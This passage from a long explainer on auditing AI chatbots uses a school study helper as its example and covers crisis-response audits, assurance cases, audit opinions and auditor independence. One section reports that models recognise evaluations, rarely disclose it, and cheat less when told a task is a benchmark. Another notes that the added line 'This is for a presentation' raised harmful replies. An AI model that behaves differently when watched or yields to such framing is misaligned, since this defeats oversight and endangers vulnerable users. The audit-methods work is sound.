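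Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade each risk by its worst test result instead of the mean, and note whether the problem is isolated or widespread. This prevents a good average from hiding a poor result, but the worst result may be partly due to chance. Suppose the helper is tested with 20 conversations for each of its 42 combinations of subject, language and input, and the true failure rate is 2% in all of them. There is a better than nine in ten chance that at least one combination will show a failure rate of 10% or more. The auditor should therefore retest the worst combination with fresh conversations before reporting it.

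Adversarial tests, in which the tester tries to make the chatbot fail, can't provide R because the tester chooses the weights. For their simulated user, Liao and colleagues picked the model that produced the most failures and told it which harmful behaviour to aim for. Their 28% is a good measure of how companion models stand up to this kind of pressure, but not of how often people's conversations with companions turn unsafe.

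A small change in the attack can also shift the result a lot, in either direction. Stamatis and colleagues repeated a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that asks for harmful information about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Some versions of the prompts add the line "This is for a presentation". On the self-harm prompts, the line raised the share of harmful replies from 12.7% to 58.1% for the model Kimi K2 and from 0.4% to 10% for Ash, but lowered it from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2. Nobody knows how often real teenagers add such a line, but the results prove that the failures exist, and an auditor can use the same attack on two versions of a chatbot to see which resists it better.

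### What outside audits have found

Most published audits of chatbots by outsiders rely only on the access that any customer has. The *ChatGPT for Teens* audit is one of the most thorough. For this audit, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media charity Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI introduced a collection of settings and filters for users aged 13 to 17, and the institute then ran the same prompts again. It used more than 4,000 prompts in total. The table shows how often replies to the 201 prompts that psychiatrists had marked named a crisis hotline.

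| Topic | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All marked prompts | 33% | 23% |

The bottom row suggests a moderate decline, but the rows above it include a near-total collapse on depression and a large improvement on substance use. A hotline was also only one of the acceptable responses. The share of replies with any suitable resource, including a referral to a doctor or therapist, fell from 77% to 74%. The difference is about six prompts and could easily be chance, but both figures are well below the 95% the Institute requires for clear crisis disclosures. The share of replies that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The Institute's experts also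 thought much of the advice after the launch was clinically sound.

ChatGPT asked questions far less often after the launch, which was one of the clearer changes. Before the launch, nearly all replies to the marked prompts contained at least one question, often a check such as whether the teenager felt faint, compared with 13% afterwards. One of the later replies without a question was to a tester whose "friend" had sent a picture of a cut and said goodbye.

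The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, a judgement made by its staff and advisers. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, a severe harm that occurs at meaningful frequency drives the overall rating, however well the product does elsewhere. The before-and-after comparison is weaker than the results for each period, because OpenAI may have changed the model between July and September, and the Institute acknowledges that it can't separate the two effects. The Institute tested only from the San Francisco area and did not test voice.

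The audit had a fairly well-defined domain, since OpenAI states which ages and features the teen settings cover. Some of its criteria came from OpenAI's published rules for users under 18. Its governance review covered more than 31 policies and other documents on privacy, but not how OpenAI approves a release or what its staff do with an alert.

In an earlier audit, Common Sense Media (2025) worked with a Stanford laboratory to test how four general assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI) respond to teenagers who need mental-health support. Harrison Dupré's *Fundamentally Unsafe* reports that the testers sent thousands of messages from teenage accounts. The chatbots had improved on explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognise other conditions, and they got much worse in long conversations. The full report, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental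 Health Support* (2025), describes the audit as a use-case review. The auditor, rather than the companies, chose the users and purpose that defined its domain, and it assessed the chatbots' replies rather than the companies' management. It rated the overall risk as unacceptable, which is more useful to parents than to engineers, who would need the failure rate for each condition.

Apps built only for mental health have a much narrower domain than general chatbots, but in 2026 Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* reported that they were often no safer than ChatGPT or Gemini. It rated Wysa, one of the most popular, an unacceptable risk. Apps that involved licensed professionals did better. In one comparison by the Youth AI Safety Institute, an explicit disclosure to mental-health apps designed for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent or guardian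 within 15 minutes. This assessment came closest to testing a safeguard that includes people, although it tested the product and not the company behind it.

Chatbots can fail on news even when their facts are correct. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes studies in which chatbots gave correct facts but lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories when the questioning was gradual or sympathetic. An auditor who asked one question at a time and scored only factual accuracy would have passed many of those replies.

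### What logs and configuration add

Brundage and colleagues call tests of public products "valuable but insufficient", and the ChatGPT audit shows why. OpenAI's system can alert a linked parent when a teenager's conversation suggests a crisis. The testers set up more than a dozen new accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, often in explicit terms ("I just need to make a plan to end it"). No parent received an alert. The main tests, which ran for weeks, triggered four alerts. The Institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

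OpenAI then said that alerts work only after a parent's account has been linked for about three hours. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time and some for longer, and the Institute stood by its interpretation. That interpretation may well be right, but an auditor who could read the configuration could have checked the rule directly instead of inferring it from a few emails.

| Access | What the auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
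|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the helper replies to chosen messages, and whether an alert reaches a test account | How often real pupils send such messages, and why a safeguard failed |
| Logs and configuration | Real wording, real frequencies, actual replies in emergencies, and the settings in force | Anything the logs omit, and how the helper would handle a situation that hasn't come up |
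| Model internals | Whether the model treats a conversation as a test, and sometimes what influenced a reply | How often failures occur in use |

The study of Ash is a good example of using conversation logs to test safeguards, but it is not an outside audit. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, and the other two are at universities. The study sampled 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. A language model flagged 800 for possible suicide risk or self-harm. Ash's safety classifier had already caught 456 of these, and clinicians read the remaining 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80, and the three failures all concerned self-harm.

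Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. But the 800 include 456 conversations that the clinicians didn't read and hundreds more in which they found no risk. Among the confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, the rate was 3.8%. Their other main figure also depends on the denominator. Ash failed in none of the 600 random conversations that clinicians reviewed, so its failure rate across all conversations is probably below 0.5%. But only six of the 600 involved any risk, and with no failures in six cases, the failure rate for users at risk could still be as high as 39%.

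Even so, no test through the public interface could have found those three conversations. The study also had a clear domain, although it covered only suicide and self-harm in the logs, not the company's governance. An outside auditor with the same access could use the same design and choose the denominators without sharing the company's interest in a low rate.

Documents and logs are also hard to interpret without someone to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with nothing. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says. For the study helper, an auditor might need an hour with the engineer who set the distress filter's threshold.

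Access to the model's internals lets an auditor measure what happens inside the model while it produces a reply. The education company can't offer this access because it rents the model, so the auditor would need the developer's help. Most audits of an operator can be done without such access, but it becomes more useful if the auditor suspects that the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

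### When a model recognises a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reported in December 2026 that models increasingly suspect they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they think they are being watched. Its report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), covers the most capable models, mainly as agents that carry out long tasks. According to a Chinese news report on it, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

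An auditor can't count on a model to disclose that it recognises an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The model before it identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed this more often (11%).

How much this changes the results is much less clear. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. With an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, so the figures may not apply to a homework helper. Krywko reports that researchers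 at the non-profit lab Transluce varied whom a model believed it was talking to and found only small effects on average, although models tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously.

Developers can look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, but so far this has not settled the matter either. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal measurements linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers don't know how much to correct the test results, or even in which direction. A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well, but it might also take an invented pupil's distress less seriously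 than a real one's.

The obvious precaution is to make the tests look like ordinary use, with spelling mistakes, half-finished homework and accounts that have a history. Chiodo would go further and sample the model's replies when nothing indicates that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is less convinced by random samples of real conversations because they don't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor of the study helper can use both realistic tests and samples of real conversations, since the company's logs already contain replies to real pupils.

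Suppose the helper fails in 2% of 300 test conversations about distress and in 8% of 300 real ones. That gap is too large to be chance, but it could have a cause such as pupils writing less clearly than the testers. To find out, the auditor can send the real pupils' messages, without identifying details, to a test copy of the helper. If the copy fails as often as the live helper did, the pupils' wording probably explains the gap, and the auditor needs more realistic test scripts. If it fails much less often, the helper may be performing better because of the test setting, and the auditor should rely on the 8% figure.

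## How do findings support a claim that the chatbot is safe enough?

A head teacher deciding whether pupils may use the study helper needs a conclusion, not just a list of failure rates, and a way to judge how well the evidence supports it. Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim, based on evidence that someone independent has examined. An assurance case is the written argument for that confidence. It breaks the main claim into sub-claims, links each to evidence, and lists the argument's assumptions.

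Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition that requires the case to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case, like an audit, is therefore specific to an operating domain.

Safety cases for the most capable AI models sometimes argue that the model can't do the harmful thing, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls an inability argument. This argument is little help to the education company, because a chatbot that can explain a chemical reaction can also explain it to a pupil who might try it with household bleach. The company therefore has to argue that its safeguards work.

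### An assurance case for the study helper

Suppose the company wants to tell schools that the study helper was safe enough from January to June for pupils aged 13 to 17 who used it within its published domain. The case for this claim might have six sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards: the company knows what could seriously hurt a pupil | The hazard table, 1,000 random conversations, recent complaints | The sampled weeks resemble the rest of the period |
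| Replies: the helper responds properly to each serious hazard | Test conversations, with at least 299 on suicide | The tests resemble what pupils write, and the grader catches most failures |
| Alerts: the distress filter notices pupils in danger | The same tests, compared with the filter's log | Test accounts have the same settings as pupils' accounts |
| Response: an adult acts on each alert within ten minutes | A sample of 60 of the 650 alerts, and staff interviews | The times in the log are correct |
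| Boundary: the helper copes when a conversation leaves the domain | Boundary tests, and real conversations from outside the domain | Pupils haven't found a trick that the testers missed |
| Changes: pupils used the version that the auditor tested | Release approvals, the prompt's edit history, the log of model versions | The developer reports its model version truthfully |

"Safe enough" needs a definition before the audit starts. Here it could mean a failure rate below 1% in each group of conversations that might end in serious harm, and a response within ten minutes to at least 95% of alerts. The auditor can check whether the helper stayed within these limits, but testing can't show that the limits were right. Schools and parents should have a say in setting them, because that requires judging how much risk to children is acceptable for the benefit of help with algebra.

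The argument also depends on these six sub-claims covering every likely route to serious harm, a claim that is easy to leave out. Suppose some schools open the helper through their own app, and the distress filter doesn't run there. The auditor could find good evidence for every row of the table and the top claim would still be false. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which covers practice among AI developers, describes outside reviewers tracing the whole chain from evidence to conclusion, looking for weak inferences, unstated assumptions and safety claims that are stronger than the data support.

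A reader learns more from seeing which sub-claim is weakest, and why, than from a single number for confidence in the whole case. If the auditor were 95% sure of each of the six sub-claims and they were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Without independence, it could be as low as 70% or as high as 95%. The calculation is useful because it shows that the whole case can be much less certain than any one sub-claim. But most of those 95% figures would themselves be guesses, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence scores to create an illusion of rigour. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) also rejects the idea that a single measurement can capture confidence in a case.

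### When one finding fails

The study helper's weakest sub-claim is the one about responses to alerts. Of the 60 alerts the auditor sampled, 14 (23%) got a late response or none, compared with the 5% the company allowed. Most of these 14 came in the evenings and at weekends after the duty officer left in April.

Engineers call a reason for doubting part of a case a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. The 14 alerts rebut the sub-claim about responses. If the auditor had instead found that staff could backdate entries in the log, that would undercut the sub-claim, because staff might still have answered every alert on time. Better evidence, such as phone records, could then restore support for the sub-claim, but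 to overcome the rebuttal, the company has to change how it handles alerts.

The sub-claims about replies and alerts still hold, because their evidence doesn't depend on what staff did. Pupils in danger still got the crisis line, and the filter still detected them. The sub-claim about hazards is now weaker, because five of the alerts have no recorded response and so could not have prompted anyone to revise the hazard table. The auditor should also look again at changes. If the person who left also approved prompt edits, either someone else approved the edits made since April or no one did.

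The top claim falls. Let m be the share of pupils in danger whom the filter misses, and r the share of alerts that get a late response or none. The share of pupils in danger who get no timely help from an adult is then

1 − (1 − m)(1 − r)

With a filter miss rate (m) of 1% and a late response rate (r) of 23%, the combined rate is 24%. Halving the filter's misses would lower it only to 23%, but cutting late responses to 5% would lower it to 6%, so the company should spend its money on the rota.

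A safety case is less fragile if it has a second line of defence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case for an advanced AI system and lists its known defeaters in a table. Many of them would defeat an inability argument on its own, but they are less serious here because the case relies heavily on controls and other safeguards. Some remain open, including the possibility that an AI could act faster than its overseers can respond. Open defeaters show where the case needs more evidence, but they don't by themselves invalidate it. The study helper's crisis line is also a second line of defence, but a weak one, because a 14-year-old has to decide to ring it.

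The company can restore the top claim in several ways, most obviously by repairing the alert procedure, this time with a deputy for the duty officer. The auditor then needs evidence from after the repair. If staff answer the next 59 evening and weekend alerts on time, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. At about 15 such alerts a week, this takes about four weeks.

The company could also add a condition to the domain statement that the helper runs after 4 p.m. only while a duty officer is signed in. Ordinary software can enforce this, and the auditor can test it by asking the officer to sign out and checking that the helper closes. A signed-in officer may still be asleep, so the condition limits the problem, but response times still need to be checked.

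Or the company could narrow the domain to school hours, when the schools' own staff answer the alerts. Suppose 24 of the 60 sampled alerts came in school hours and staff answered 23 of them in time. The failure rate looks much better, but with so few alerts the true rate could be as high as 21%, so the auditor would have to sample more from the log. The chatbot would also be much less useful, because students couldn't use it for homework after 4 p.m.

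None of these alters what happened between January and June. The company could claim that the helper was safe enough during school hours in those months, but this would be cherry-picking, because pupils were using it in the evenings.

### From graded findings to an opinion

Auditors grade findings by severity so that readers can distinguish paperwork errors, such as a missing signature, from missing safeguards. Scales differ, so the auditor has to define the one in use. For the study helper, a minor finding could be an unmet requirement that couldn't plausibly lead to serious harm. A finding would be serious if a control against a severe hazard failed while another still gave some protection, and critical if the pupil had no protection left. The unanswered alerts are serious rather than critical because the helper still provided the crisis line.

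The auditor then has to combine the findings into an opinion. Averaging the grades would be a mistake, because forty good findings about record-keeping can't make up for a failure to respond to one suicidal pupil. Counting only the worst finding can also mislead, since several minor findings may have the same cause. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) covers assurance on anything other than past financial results in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which requires auditors to consider errors both individually and together. It has four kinds of conclusion, and the three unfavourable ones have the same names as those for company accounts in the IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)*.

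| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example for the study helper |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified (or "unmodified") | The company's statement is right in all material respects | The helper met every limit, with a few minor findings |
| Qualified | The statement is right "except for" a material but contained problem | The helper met its limits except on photographed Spanish chemistry |
| Adverse | The problem is both material and pervasive, so the statement is wrong | The company claims that pupils in danger reach an adult quickly, and a quarter of them don't |
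| Disclaimer | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence, and the gap could be pervasive | The company deleted the filter's log |

A problem is material, roughly, if it could change a reader's decision. Under the standard, it is pervasive if it isn't confined to specific aspects of the subject, or if it affects a substantial proportion of it. For a safety claim, the auditor should decide in advance that failing to control a potentially fatal hazard is enough to reject the claim, however rarely the hazard occurs. Otherwise, even if staff ignored every alert, an auditor who looked only at proportions would consider the problem contained and issue a qualified opinion, because it would affect only 0.05% of conversations.

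The opinion also depends on the wording of the company's statement. If the company states that it met twelve listed criteria but missed one, a qualified opinion is reasonable. If it states that the helper was safe enough for pupils, the same evidence supports an adverse opinion, because that claim depends on the missed criterion. A company that expects to miss a criterion therefore has a reason to prefer the list. IAASB also lets auditors give a separate conclusion on each aspect of the subject, which would be more useful to a school than a single overall conclusion.

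Audits need a separate category for missing evidence. Kim and colleagues put "inadequate access" at the bottom of their four-point scale, below failure to meet baseline expectations, and give the whole system the worst of its individual ratings. A system with one known failure and one area the auditor couldn't examine is therefore rated "inadequate access", and a reader who sees only the rating doesn't learn of the failure. The accounting rule is better because it requires an auditor who lacks evidence on one matter but knows of a material error in another to describe both. Without this rule, a company could withhold its worst records and hope for a disclaimer instead of an adverse opinion. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason.

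### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors can both reach a favourable conclusion about the study helper after doing very different amounts of work, so accountants distinguish reasonable assurance from limited assurance. To give reasonable assurance, an auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the company met its criteria." An auditor giving limited assurance accepts a higher risk and states the conclusion negatively: "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company failed to meet them. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), explains that no auditor can give absolute assurance because the risk never falls to zero.

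In practice, an auditor giving limited assurance asks staff more questions, tests fewer controls and selects fewer items. One alert in 12 had no record of any response. If the helper's auditor had drawn ten alerts instead of 60, the chance of selecting none of these would have been 42% rather than about 0.5%. An auditor who relied only on interviews and the January walkthrough could have found no problem and truthfully reported that "nothing has come to our attention".

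Most head teachers would probably not notice the difference between the two wordings. The IAASB requires a limited-assurance report to include a statement that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable-assurance engagement. The auditor should put that statement next to the conclusion. The standard allows an auditor to combine the two levels, which matters for a chatbot that talks to distressed children, because limited assurance seems too little for the most dangerous hazards but may be enough for the quality of the history answers.

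A report's conclusion also depends on the dates it covers. A point-in-time report covers the design of controls on one day, while a period report covers how they worked over several months. SOC 2 reports on service companies come in both forms, called type 1 and type 2. *AI assessments*, by the accountancy body ACCA and the accounting firm EY, lists a German standard for auditing AI, IDW PS 861, that similarly has separate "adequacy" and "effectiveness" audits. A point-in-time report on the study helper dated 31 March would have been favourable, and so would a period report covering January to March, but the period report for January to June contains the failure. None of these reports covers July. IAASB suggests that auditors point out that past effectiveness is not relevant to later periods, because conditions change and compliance can deteriorate.

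### The levels in "Frontier AI Auditing"

An accountant's level of assurance describes how much work supports a conclusion. For the largest AI companies, it also matters how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that address this.

| Level | Access and evidence | What the auditor may conclude | What can still go unnoticed |
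|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents; statements by the company | Testing in the time available found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the systems' insides; logs, decision records, past incidents and the company's safety case; interviews across departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment |
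| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, and authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | The company carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

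Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced AI companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately, expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026, and thought the two highest levels might be ready in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

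The AAL names are easily confused with the accountants' terms. "Limited" at AAL-1 describes how much the auditor knows about a company and how much the company could be hiding. An auditor of the study helper could give reasonable assurance on one narrow claim, such as response times over six months, while knowing very little about the rest of the company. The AAL scale combines breadth, access and resistance to deception in one number, which makes large companies easier to compare but doesn't show which of the three is lacking.

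### How much of this suits a chatbot operator?

AAL-2 fits the study helper best. At AAL-2, the auditor reads logs and decision records, interviews staff, repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the tested version is the one in use. AAL-1 would give the auditor only a few weeks with school accounts, the system prompt and a folder of policies. With that access, the auditor could discover that the helper explains how to make chlorine, but probably not that an alert goes to a former employee's phone.

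Much of the two higher levels concerns secret training runs and the chips they run on, and the education company has neither. It could deceive an auditor much more easily, for example by giving the auditor's accounts a more careful system prompt than pupils get. Accounts the company doesn't know about, a comparison with real conversations and a tamper-evident record of prompt edits should be enough to catch this in most cases, so the auditor doesn't need to inspect hardware. These measures come from the higher levels, but they are affordable.

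Because the education company rents its model, the auditor has to take the developer's word for which model produced a reply and how the developer trained it, however much access the company gives. The auditor might have strong evidence about the company's staff, good evidence about the helper's replies and almost none about the model's training. The auditor should report these separately, because one level for the whole chatbot would hide the differences.

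Cost is another difference. Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, though with very high uncertainty. A small education company couldn't pay that. But their estimate is for companies with many models and thousands of decisions to examine, so it is a poor guide to the cost of auditing one homework chatbot.

Operators would do better to use the scheme's descriptions of each level than its labels. An "AAL-2 chatbot" would sound like a safety grade, but the level measures only how thorough the audit was. The most useful part of the scheme is its list, for each level, of what the auditor could not have detected.

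### Objections

Meta's chatbot guidelines are the best example of the complaint that compliance isn't safety, because the rules themselves were unsafe. Companies also tend to treat criteria as targets. If a reply must contain the crisis number to pass, a company can add it to every reply, needed or not. Kim and colleagues worry that companies will use frameworks like theirs for "performative compliance".

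An assurance case helps because its top claim is about safety, so someone has to explain why meeting the criteria would keep pupils safe. The auditor can challenge that explanation and refuse criteria that are too weak or too vague. According to ACCA and EY, vague and subjective criteria can sometimes make it difficult to give any assurance. But the auditor can't check for a hazard that nobody has imagined, so a favourable opinion only ever means that the chatbot is safe enough with respect to the hazards people thought to ask about.

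Another complaint is that finding nothing wrong doesn't show that nothing is wrong. This is partly true. Clean tests do put an upper limit on a failure rate, and more generally, a clean result is worth as much as the test's chance of finding the problem. Suppose there is a 30% chance, before the audit, that the helper's evening cover has broken down. Let f be that chance and d the probability that a check would reveal the breakdown. After a clean result, and assuming no false alarms, the chance of a breakdown is

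f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)]

An interview with a manager might reveal the breakdown one time in five, so a clean interview lowers the chance of a breakdown only from 30% to 26%. An unannounced test message on a Saturday evening might reveal it nine times in ten, so a clean result lowers the chance from 30% to 4%. The auditor should therefore report how the company could have failed each check, not only that it passed.

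People who write an assurance case want it to succeed, which makes them prone to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what they already believe. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of research, reports that software testers tend to run more tests that confirm a program's expected behaviour than ones that could reveal its failures. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but *Assurance 2.0* (2020) points out that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. They may also struggle to find the argument in a case hundreds of pages long, a task *LLMs as Judges* (2025) calls "industrial archaeology".

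The remedy in *Assurance 2.0* is to document the search for defeaters in the case, and sometimes to write a countercase that argues for the opposite of the top claim. Somebody who had to argue that the study helper was unsafe would soon have asked who answers the phone on a Saturday night. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 12 of 19 practitioners described using arguments that challenge or defeat a case, though this is not evidence that the practice leads to safer products. A company can also fill its table with weak objections that are easy to rebut. *Defeater Cards* therefore calls for a written reason whenever someone dismisses a defeater, so that a reviewer can check it. For the study helper, the auditor should add some defeaters that the company didn't choose.

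The hardest problem is that a pass may encourage people to use the chatbot outside its domain. For example, a tutoring centre for 10-year-olds might sign up because the chatbot is advertised as "independently audited". The audit would then have made those children less safe, even though everything in it was correct. ACCA and EY ask policymakers to address such "expectation gaps" between what people think an assessment covers and what it actually covers. Under IAASB's rules, the auditor must warn readers when the criteria were designed for a specific purpose, and may restrict who receives the report. The auditor can also forbid the company by contract from quoting the verdict without the domain, and can check the logs for younger children at the next audit. These measures reduce the problem, but the auditor can't control how schools interpret the report.

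### What a usable report contains

For the study helper, the opinion might read like this:

> In our opinion, the company's claim that the study helper was safe enough for pupils aged 13 to 17 between 1 January and 30 June is not justified, because staff answered about a quarter of distress alerts late or not at all. The helper's own replies met the company's published limits in English and Spanish, by text and photograph. We did not examine use by younger pupils or any later version.

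To rely on this or dispute it, a reader needs the details behind it. The minimum contents for an audit report in the accounting standard and in Brundage and colleagues' proposal overlap a good deal, and a report on a chatbot needs a few additions.

| Disclosure | For the study helper |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and who made it | The company's statement to schools, word for word |
| Domain, version and dates | The full domain statement, the model version, the prompt and filter settings, January to June |
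| Criteria and their source | The limits on failures and response times, and who agreed to them |
| Level of assurance for each conclusion | Reasonable for replies and alerts, limited for the accuracy of history answers |
| Work done | How the auditor chose the 60 alerts, who wrote the test conversations, how often the grader missed failures |
| Results with their denominators | 14 of 60 alerts, not just "some delays" |
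| Use outside the domain | 12% of sampled conversations, and what they were about |
| Exclusions and refusals | The developer's training records, which the auditor asked for and didn't get |
| Findings, grades and the company's reply | One serious finding, and the new rota that the company promises |
| Assumptions and expiry | The changes after which the company may no longer quote each finding |

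Recommendations belong in the report too, but IAASB requires auditors to keep them clearly separate from the conclusion. Otherwise a reader may take "we recommend a second duty officer" as a helpful suggestion, when the lack of one is the reason the claim failed. IAASB also considers vague references to its standard, ISAE 3000, potentially misleading. For example, "performed by reference to ISAE 3000" sounds like compliance with the standard but doesn't commit the auditor to it.

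Some of this is too sensitive to publish, such as the wording that gets past the distress filter. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the company's board the full report and the public a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Schools need more than a press release, whatever a law may require the company to publish. The auditor should refuse to sign the statement if the summary leaves out the domain, the denominators or the serious finding.

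## What makes an auditor independent and competent?

An auditor who refuses to sign a misleading summary may lose the client. If the education company chose the auditor, pays the fee and decides whom to hire next year, the auditor has a reason to judge the wording acceptable.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, attribute weak independence more to how companies set up audits than to auditors' character. When a company selects and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and has little obligation to act on the result, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", in which a company examines itself. The education company could limit the audit to school hours, hand over only the incident register and keep the right to withhold the report. Its own staff could have reached the same result from the same files, so hiring an outsider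 would only let the company advertise the audit as independent.

Raji and colleagues take their examples from companies that sell hiring software. Pymetrics took part in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit", in which it helped frame the questions. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope, announced the results through its own publicists and required readers to sign a confidentiality agreement first. These arrangements leave outsiders unable to tell whether the findings were right.

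### Six decisions

Raji and colleagues also compared 13 audit schemes from other fields, ten of them third-party. In six of the ten, including those for company accounts, organic food and children's products, the audited company chooses and pays a private auditor. In the other four, including nursing-home inspections, the regulator chooses the auditor and a public body does the work. Letting companies choose their auditors is therefore common, but all six schemes that allow it also require accreditation, meaning that an official body must first approve the auditor. Chatbot auditors usually need no such approval.

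| Decision | Usual arrangement | A stronger one for the study helper | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The company | The schools draw a name from an approved list | Everyone on the list depends on the same few companies for other work |
| Who pays? | The company, directly | A fund that all operators pay into, at a fixed fee | A low fee buys shallow work |
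| Who sets the scope? | The company, by contract | A published minimum, which the auditor may extend | The minimum omits a new hazard |
| Who accredits the auditor? | Nobody | A body that reviews finished audits and can suspend the auditor | The reviewers check the paperwork but not the testing |
| Who sees the report? | Whomever the company chooses | The board and the schools | Readers ignore the limits |
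| What follows from a bad result? | Whatever the company decides | A deadline for repairs, then a retest | Nobody enforces the deadline |

Fixing one of these can achieve little if the company still controls the others. An auditor paid from a common fund still wants to please the education company if the company can choose a different auditor next year. A randomly assigned auditor with a narrow scope will miss the evening alerts, even if it reports honestly.

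### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that such changes work comes from factories in India. Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

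Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. This reduction is modest but important, because more honest reports would be of little use if plants didn't change their behavior.

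The trial can't show which of the changes produced the results, because the plants got all the changes together. Raji and colleagues summarize what appears to be this trial in one sentence, which mentions only payment. A policymaker who read that sentence might set up a fund and skip the repeat measurements, which could be a mistake.

Repeat checks are a stronger deterrent for an auditor with many clients. Suppose a second team repeats a share c of all audits, chosen at random, and always notices a false one. An auditor who falsifies k audits escapes detection with probability

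(1 − c)ᵏ

If a second team repeats one audit in ten, an auditor who falsifies 20 audits has a 12% chance of escaping detection. An auditor who falsifies three has a 73% chance. Chatbot auditors have far fewer clients than the auditors of Indian factories, so the second team would have to repeat a larger share of their work.

Chatbot audits are also harder to repeat than smoke measurements. The second team needs the same model version, and its graders can disagree in good faith with the first auditor about whether a reply to a distressed pupil was adequate. The simplest solution is to keep every test conversation so that the second team can regrade the replies, and to have that team hold some new conversations of its own.

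### Customers, consulting and familiarity

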